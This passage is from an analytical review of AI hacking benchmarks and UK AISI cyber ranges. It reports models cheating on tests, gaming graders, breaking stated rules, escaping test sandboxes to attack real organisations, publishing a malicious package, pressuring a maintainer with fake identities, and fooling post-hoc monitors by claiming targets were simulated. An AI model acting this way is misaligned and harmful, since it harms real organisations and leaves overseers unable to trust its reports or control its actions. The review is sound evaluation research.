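Both limits may also make the strongest models look less capable than they are. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it kept exploiting more flaws throughout, whereas nearly all of Opus 4.6's successes came within the first half hour. Lee and Brumley argue that their turn limit did not hold the public models back, because failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. This is reasonable for most of the models, but when Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox, it took 206 turns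 on average, with a standard deviation of 67. Some runs probably got out close to the limit, and some failed runs might have succeeded with a few more turns.

Neither limit is much of a guide to what an attacker would pay. At the average cost per task, running GPT-5.5 on all of ExploitGym would cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each intended flaw it exploited with the defences off.

### Two definitions of code execution

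In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, the agent succeeds by making V8 launch a small helper program that can read the secret. Lee and Brumley think this is too lenient for their purpose, because an agent might launch the helper through a debugging-only feature or by a route that works only because the sandbox is off. An attacker could not use either against an ordinary browser. Their own check requires the agent's instructions to run in the part of V8 that handles a page's code, and to do something there that no page can do legitimately.

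ExploitBench acknowledges that its check works only for V8 and rejects an attack that ends by launching an existing program or that runs in a different part of the engine. Either kind of attack could be just as bad for the victim. ExploitBench says that ExploitGym's check is better for finding out how many flaws lead to code execution of any kind.

Wang and colleagues also weakened the objection by removing the built-in functions that would have made launching the helper easy, and by reporting results with the sandbox on. Those results are the ones to compare with ExploitBench.

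Lee and Brumley have a better case against using a language model as a judge, because the model's verdict can change from one reading to the next. But ExploitGym's judge only decides which flaw an attack used, since the secret already proves that the attack worked. Without the judge, GPT-5.5's score would rise from 120 to 210.

### Primitives in the Linux and Windows kernels

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tests the middle of the ladder. Its 25 Linux tasks and 20 Windows tasks each required a single primitive, such as leaking a protected address or writing a chosen value to a chosen place. As in ExploitBench, the targets were chosen at random for each run.

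The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded on 14 Linux tasks and one Windows task when it had only a description and the patch. With a sample input that triggered the flaw, it succeeded on 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, and the Windows tasks all required a primitive that the Linux tasks did not, so the results can't show that Windows is harder to attack.

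The Linux results again show that crash counts can mislead. Without the sample input, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex each crashed the kernel or triggered a memory error on 17 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 15. Yet Sonnet 4.6 produced the required primitive on seven tasks, GPT-5.4 on five and GPT-5.3-Codex on three.

A primitive is also far easier to achieve than a finished attack. Opus 4.6 exploited only one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws, even when given a crash input and with the defences turned off. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use different flaws and limits, but the gap between their results is too wide for those differences to explain fully.

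Jang and colleagues also measured two things that a single score hides:

- **Luck.** GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 25 Linux tasks with the sample input in its original run. In five more runs it solved between 8 and 13 each time, but 21 different tasks at least once.
- **The scaffold.** Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 of 70 tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode, an alternative scaffold, with the same tools and limits. All of Claude Code's lead came from Linux. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 solved five tasks in Claude Code and six in OpenCode.

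Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, so a score on this test measures the model and its scaffold together.

### Heelan's experiment on a smaller engine

In January 2026, a few months before these tests appeared, Heelan gave a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, to agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He set them six tasks with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks.

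The number 40 means little, because every exploit used the same flaw. In 2011, AEG had already produced thousands of exploits for a handful of flaws. GPT-5.2's success each time Heelan changed the defences is more informative. The flaw was also new, so the agents could not have remembered an exploit for it. But QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than V8, and the public models' results on ExploitBench a few months later show that success on QuickJS does not carry over easily to V8.

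### A perfect score and a fresh set of flaws

ExploitBench was saturated within four months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the old flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | New V8 flaws |
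|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | not tested |

According to Epoch AI, the ExploitBench percentage it takes from the public leaderboard is the average share of the 16 steps that a model completes. A model that completed 14 steps on every flaw, but never controlled where the program went next, would score 87.5% without ever achieving code execution. If OpenAI used the same measure, the 78.5% in the ExploitBench column does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 78.5% of the flaws. A perfect score, however, means that a model achieved code execution on all 41 flaws.

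The new test counts only code execution, so GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% can't be attributed to memory alone. Astra's fall from 100% to 39% is more informative, but it also has several possible causes. The model may have remembered old exploits or techniques. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, the agents had to attack official releases of Chrome as well as V8, and OpenAI says some of the flaws may not allow code execution.

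OpenAI also blames the 300-turn limit for GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%, and says the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. With that figure, Astra's score is about 3.4 times its predecessor's instead of seven times. So a limit chosen to treat models equally can still change the comparison a great deal.

OpenAI removed the time limit on ExploitGym, so Astra's 42.4% is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17% in two hours. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, against 13% for the ordinary GPT-5.5 in the original tests. Specialised training and looser limits probably each explain part of that increase. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws and the original rules, Astra exploited about 380 of them, so at least 42% of the flaws are exploitable, up from a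 previous minimum of 27%.

### Tests that supply the flaw

None of these tests measures discovery, because they all tell the agent which flaw to use. An attacker who has a published patch is in much the same position as the agent in ExploitBench, but one who wants to break into fully patched software must first find a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real systems in which the agent may have to find the flaw itself.

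Some agents found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's new V8 test and used them in its attack. In ExploitGym, 90 of GPT-5.5's successful attacks and 69 of Mythos Preview's used a flaw other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases, it decided that the intended flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another. But ExploitGym uses old versions of software, and a model may already know about flaws that people have since found in them, so these totals may include flaws that the agents did not discover themselves.

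## The UK's simulated company networks

In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, an agent attacks a single program, but someone who attacks a company usually has to get through many machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges to test whether agents can do this. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them unrealistic and too simple, with little of the monitoring that real defenders do.

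### Thirty-two steps to a full takeover

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI divides it into 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. This estimate is less reliable than Cybench's human times, which came from teams in actual contests.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

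Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Based on these ten attempts, an attacker who made three would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

The completions alone are also weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and three of their combined 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about 21% of the time.

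Counting steps gets more information from the same runs, because an attempt that ends at step 25 scores higher than one that ends at step 5. It also let AISI track progress before any model could finish, when every pass rate would have been zero.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps mixes complete takeovers with attempts that stopped well short of one. Its ten runs completed about 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged only about 18, a little past halfway. It would be unfair to compare that 18 directly with Opus 4.6's 16, since it leaves out Mythos Preview's best runs.

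The steps vary in difficulty, so completing 16 of the 32 isn't necessarily half the work. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so a single difficult step can block all the steps after it. A model that is only slightly better at that step may suddenly complete many more, and the increase in its average will then overstate how much its ability improved.

### Ten million tokens or a hundred million

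AISI gave each model a token budget and plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens spent. The models completed more steps as the budget grew. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more.

The score of 22 steps therefore applies only to a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview would have scored lower with 10 million and probably higher with 500 million. The ranking of two models can also reverse as the budget grows, as it did for the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast between six and 24 hours.

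AISI did not run every model equally often or for equally long:

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

Mythos Preview is a better model than GPT-4o, but its final score also reflects a token budget ten times as large. The two models can be compared fairly only at 10 million tokens or less. In the middle rows, the averages above 10 million tokens come from far fewer runs, so a bend in the curve there could be due to the change in sample rather than the model.

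An attacker who runs out of tokens can buy more. In AISI's later tests, a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens cost about $230. Few criminals who expected to extort money from a company would give up after spending that much, so AISI's results at 100 million tokens are better read as a minimum for what attackers could achieve.

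### Stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). The model failed to complete the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore warns against concluding that models can hack office networks but not industrial ones, and the failure is almost no evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

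This can happen in any long test. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording whether an agent ever reaches the point where it could use the ability the test is meant to measure. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to find a piece of information, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the information. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs failed before it found the information, which made it seem bad at remembering and reusing it when judged by the final results.

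The team tested this explanation by sending the model a hint that helped only with the search. The model found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% of runs with a message of the same length but without useful guidance. When the team repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint made the model less likely to find the information, so an explanation of why one model fails may be wrong for its successor.

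For Cooling Tower, the obvious remedy would be to start some runs after the IT sections. Those runs would show whether a model could do the industrial part, though not whether it could carry out the whole attack.

### Zero Energy

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It then built several harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker.

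The network took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems in the network, one each for the company's offices, network management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors them for malicious activity.

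The agent started on a machine connected to this network, with the usual security-testing tools but no login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it had to prove it had done so by obtaining a secret belonging to their main administrator account. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
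| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out makes little difference, since counting it as a failure would still give 11 out of 12, or 92%.

Headlines focused on the fastest of twelve runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

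The token budget affected scores here too. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs needed at least 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have cut its score from 100% to at most 50%.

Twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's true success rate on this network at at least about 74%, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. The model attacked the same network in every run, and repeating the runs can't show whether that network happened to have a weakness that these models are good at finding. Fuzzing researchers had the same problem when they ranked fuzzers on a single program.

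Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Both Astra models solved it every time, so their results on it now differ only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about 40% as much.

The jump from no successes to success on every attempt also makes the progress since GPT-5.6 Sol look more sudden than it probably was. On a test with a single final goal, a model that nearly reaches it gets no credit. Irregular, a security company, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own test, CyScenarioBench, and their average success rates were 27% and 59%. The improvement is large, but the 27% suggests that the older model could already do a good part of this kind of work.

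### What removing the planted route added

An agent that gets stuck on a range with a planted route can assume it has overlooked something, and anything odd it notices is probably a clue. The range's makers are also likely to choose weaknesses they already know, and descriptions of these may have been in a model's training data.

AISI tried to leave no way into Zero Energy, so it could not promise that one existed. The models had to find potential weaknesses in the network themselves. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling this "original and experimental security research".

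AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. But the ranges themselves may partly explain the difference. A network with a planted route gives an agent little reason to do original research, so earlier models may have been capable of more than they showed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is better evidence of a real change, because that model attacked the range that required original research.

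There was already some evidence that models could find a long attack route nobody had planted. AISI describes a configuration mistake on a shared computing system that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it required combining five independent steps. One model found the whole chain for under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to reveal it. Zero Energy adds repeated success on a network that specialists had deliberately secured.

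Leaving out the route also creates problems for the testers, who can't list the steps in advance and so lose the simple partial score that made The Last Ones informative. Failures are also hard to interpret until somebody succeeds. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were not capable enough or the network had no usable weakness. ExploitGym has the same problem with flaws that nobody has yet exploited. The Astra models' successes showed that Zero Energy did have a usable weakness, and without them GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would mean little.

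### Nobody was watching

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't show what the models would do in public use. That limit matters a lot for judging what an ordinary customer could do, because OpenAI's filters had completely stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. It doesn't weaken the finding about the models' capabilities.

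Safeguards also work only as long as attackers can't get a similar model without them. The NCSC, citing AISI, estimates that freely downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The NCSC expects downloadable models to have comparable hacking abilities in 2027, when users may be able to remove any built-in safeguards.

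A more serious limit is that The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent wasn't penalized for doing things that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. The simulated network is also small but has to contain enough weaknesses for a 32-step attack, so it probably has more of them per machine than a typical company's network. An agent that tries things at random would then succeed more often than it would against a typical company.

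Zero Energy was better defended. Its endpoint protection could automatically interfere with an attack, but no person or AI system investigated what it detected. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, and experiments on a live network tend to leave traces. An attentive security team might have disconnected the agent's machine in the first hour. We can't tell from the test how often that would happen, or whether the models could have worked more quietly if they had needed to.

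How much this matters depends on the victim. A bank with staff watching its network around the clock is much better protected than Zero Energy was. A small firm where nobody checks alerts until Monday morning may not be, because even GPT-6 Astra's typical run of 42.6 hours fits into a weekend. Noticing an intruder isn't always enough, either. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. A company that cleans up only part of an attack could therefore make the next one easier.

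RAND argues that tests should now include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but notes that such tests are much more complex and expensive. They would also be harder to score, because the result would depend on the defenders' skill as well as the attacker's.

### The mistake in the router

The agents also started from a better position than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login and still had to defeat those services.

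This undermines any claim that the models broke into a hardened company from outside. They may well have been able to, but AISI didn't test it. Their attacks were closer to the work of an intruder who already has a foothold, and AISI described Mythos Preview's attack on The Last Ones in similar terms. The error doesn't fully explain the models' success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never solved the range.

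It also shows the limits of having experts check a network beforehand. The NCSC reviewed the design, but people can still make mistakes when they build a sound design. Real companies make such mistakes too, so a model that exploits one shows a useful skill. But a single accidental opening available in every run works much like a planted route, and all 23 successful runs had it.

AISI also had to weaken the network by turning off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets, because they did not work well on simulated machines. Standard defences had made a large difference in ExploitGym. Nobody has measured the effect of turning them off on Zero Energy, but it could be considerable because the agents' goal was a login secret. The network's software also lacked any updates issued since the start of September, so it was at least two months out of date when AISI tested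 GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That probably matters less, because many companies take longer than that to install updates.

Zero Energy differs from real companies in other ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small and keeps everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. It also has no forgotten old machines, which often give attackers an easy way in, and no employees to deceive. An agent in a real network would have more to search through but also more mistakes to find.

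AISI calls the result a floor on what the models can do, because better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve it. The argument is convincing for this network. But the models could do worse against a company with the missing protections turned on and somebody watching, since both would make the task harder.

The NCSC's practical conclusion depends less on these details. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thinks the newest models could, and probably would, get into some British companies' networks, given the level of security the agency usually sees. His inference seems reasonable, since Zero Energy, even with its faults, was more secure than many organisations are. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is addressed to all organisations.

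AISI also says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can develop new exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Zero Energy closely matches the second description. There is some doubt about whether the targets were "hardened", because some protections were off, and about whether the attack was tested "from start to finish", because of the router. AISI could remove the second doubt by fixing the router and running GPT-6.2 Astra twelve more times, which would cost about $2,000 at the median cost per run.

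## Cheating and set-up faults in tests of AI hacking

The router mistake in Zero Energy gave every agent a head start, but the agents still had to break into the company's systems. Other faults let an agent get the answer without hacking, or make the task impossible. Hacking tests are especially prone to cheating because they tell an agent to obtain a secret and give it tools for getting into places it isn't supposed to be.

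### Twenty-one of 22 models

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench. Each agent had half an hour, a command line and a web search tool. Players have published solutions to these puzzles online.

The team counted it as cheating if an agent searched the web for a puzzle's flag or solution, or searched its own computer for the flag or for files that belonged to the test. Failed attempts also counted. Agents could look up general techniques on the web.

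When the prompt didn't mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and on average they did so on 33% of the puzzles. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37%) involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench found lower rates, 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, partly because they defined cheating more narrowly.

The 37% figure needs careful interpretation. The agents had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions, so "cheating" is a strong word for what many of them did. A pass also counted as cheated even if the agent searched for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself.

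The team repeated the experiment with two warnings. The mild one told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer. The severe one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows some of the models' results out of 23 puzzles. A clean solve is a pass with no sign of cheating.

| Model | Passes, no warning | Clean solves, no warning | Clean solves, mild warning | Clean solves, severe warning |
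|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of all models | 41.5% | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Only two of GPT-5.4's ten passes without a warning were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. That is a poor estimate of how far the score overstated the model's ability, because GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly with the mild warning. Opus 4.8's clean solves rose from 8 to 20 with the same warning. Both models had apparently looked up answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves.

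If the clean solves under the mild warning are the best measure of ability, counting every pass overstated the average by about 5 percentage points, and discarding every cheated pass understated it by about 10. The team recommends reporting clean solves, but this makes sense only if the prompt also forbids cheating. Each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, so differences of four puzzles or fewer may be chance.

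The mild warning reduced cheating from 33.0% of puzzles to 18.6%, and the severe warning reduced it to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe warning. Web cheating fell from 161 cases to 25. Searches of the agent's own computer rose from 15 to 29 under the mild warning and were at 20 under the severe one. In seven cases under the severe warning, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

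Four of the developers in the study publish results on hacking tests, and none reports checking those results for cheating. Anthropic, for example, reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench for Opus 4.6. Cheating may have inflated the published scores less than those in the study, because almost all the cheating when models were given no warning involved the web, and Anthropic says most of its hacking tests have no internet connection.

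AISI also found that every model it checked tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking a stated rule to take a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. On the Cybench puzzles, the model cheated 57% of the time without a warning and 9% with the severe warning. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published scores and knows of no successful cheating in them, but it says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

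### Keeping the grader out of reach

An agent may also be able to interfere with the grading itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack found a way on all ten popular benchmarks tested, got near-perfect scores on nine, and listed 219 separate flaws.

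None of the ten is a dedicated hacking test; they cover skills such as programming and using websites. But the most damaging flaws had little to do with the subject. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, and others relied on results that the agent could alter. Either flaw would be more serious in a hacking test, which is meant for agents that are good at finding such weaknesses. The audit doesn't show how often agents exploit these flaws in ordinary runs, because BenchJack was looking for them.

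A coding agent wrote patches that stopped almost all the original attacks. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four had kept the agent and grader better separated from the start. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks. In two of the four it found no remaining way to cheat, though it may have missed some.

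Test makers should therefore run the check somewhere the agent can't write to. This keeps the agent from tampering with it, but the check will still accept a correct flag that the agent copied from a website.

Using a new secret for every run, as ExploitBench does, makes a copied secret useless. But a published solution usually explains the method too, and an agent that follows published instructions for attacking the badge printer will obtain the new secret as easily as the old one. A new secret also doesn't help if the test stores it somewhere the agent can read without attacking the target.

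*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair planted flaws. It cuts the agents off from everything except their own model and keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private. Because the planted flaws are new, the grader rejects the fix that developers published for the original flaw in each project. Agents scored about the same on the public and private tasks, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that will be a sign that they have learned the answers.

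### What a transcript leaves out

Reviewing transcripts can catch cheating that the grader can't detect. Kouremetis and colleagues had a language model read every transcript and then ran a program that searched the transcripts for suspicious patterns. Where the two disagreed, the language model reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

The team added the pattern search because the language model missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. But a pattern search finds only the kinds of cheating its makers thought of. If both methods found nothing, the run normally counted as clean. Neither method can detect whether a model reproduced a solution from its training data, which is a real possibility when the solutions are public.

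Asking a model about its own behaviour is not a reliable way to check for cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI also used a language model to look for cheating, and treats the rates of cheating it found as minimums.

A model's reasoning can even mislead the reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. Monitors that review a model's reasoning after the run missed the most worrying case, because they judged from that reasoning that the target was simulated. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably.

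### Low scores that hide ability

A set-up fault can also make a capable model fail. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it, and failing it was not evidence that a model lacked the skill. The impossible task may also have encouraged cheating. The model being tested kept looking for a way around the problem until its attempt to reach AISI's testing infrastructure set off a security alert.

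Refusals are a more common reason for misleadingly low scores. If the model or its safety filter refuses a share *r* of attempts, and the model succeeds on a share *s* of the others, then

measured score = (1 − *r*) × *s*.

A model that solves 60% of the tasks it attempts, but refuses a quarter of them, will score 45%.

CWE-bench counts a blocked request as a failure, even though its tasks are defensive. Its four leading agents scored within three percentage points of one another, so a few blocked requests could change their order. If a filter had blocked 5% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, its score of 64.2% would mean it solved 67.6% of the rest, slightly more than the leader's 67.1%. Counting blocked requests as failures is the wrong way to measure ability, though it suits someone who wants to know what a customer will get.

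Leaving refused attempts out of the calculation can create a different bias, because a model may refuse the hardest tasks more often than easy ones. Testers can instead ask the developer to switch off the filters, which made a large difference in ExploitGym. But a model's safety training might still hold it back. In the Anthropic tests that led to attacks on real systems, the models ran without filters but still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests versions without that training too.

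It isn't always clear why a model stopped. In the Cybench study, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages under the mild warning, and used no tools in 13 of them. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded the whole set. If they had counted these attempts as failures, the mild warning would have seemed to remove most of the model's ability, even though the model passed four puzzles under the severe warning.

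### Real companies inside the test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents that Anthropic found. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. In total, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in seven runs.

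All seven runs used capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into one company but stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real organisations after it was unable to abandon its task.

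AISI had a similar incident with an internet connection it had deliberately opened so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

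These incidents show that a test may not be sealed even if its designers meant it to be. Anthropic's first search missed one incident, the earliest, which dated from January. After finding it, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

An open internet connection also makes scores harder to interpret. If an agent can't reach its target and attacks a real company instead, its failure to find the flag may be due to a fault in the simulated network. Runs also may not be independent. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The usual formula for the chance of success in several attempts doesn't apply if one attempt can help the next.

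### What the models took to be real

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and varied how clearly the evidence showed that the targets were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

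*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about AISI's incident. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other developers.

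It is much less certain how often a model would do this outside a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because a model may give the same reason when its surroundings are real.

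### No success rate for real attacks

The incidents are weak evidence of how often attacks on real systems succeed. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic's total includes every run that might have had internet access, whether or not the agent tried to attack anything real. AISI's rate counts attempts, and the most serious ones failed. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe the task had no permitted solution.

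The incidents don't give a success rate, because there is no count of all the real systems that agents attacked, including those they failed to break into. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but scanning a target is not the same as attacking it, and the model was free to pick an easy one. Four of Anthropic's seven runs hit the same company. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package aren't a good sample either, because at least one was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware.

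The break-ins do show that agents can get into some poorly defended systems without human help. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence of skill because its models used a previously unknown flaw, but it is a single case.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations. Real attackers can use the internet freely, so agents may look less capable under the new controls than they would be when used by an attacker. Differences between scores from before and after the change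 may therefore be partly due to the controls.

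## Results on real software and real networks

The break-ins during tests give no success rate, so checking hacking scores against events outside the laboratory requires other records. Software makers publish the flaws they fix, and security agencies describe the attacks that victims report. One research team has also compared agents with professional testers on a working network.

### About fifteen tests in one index

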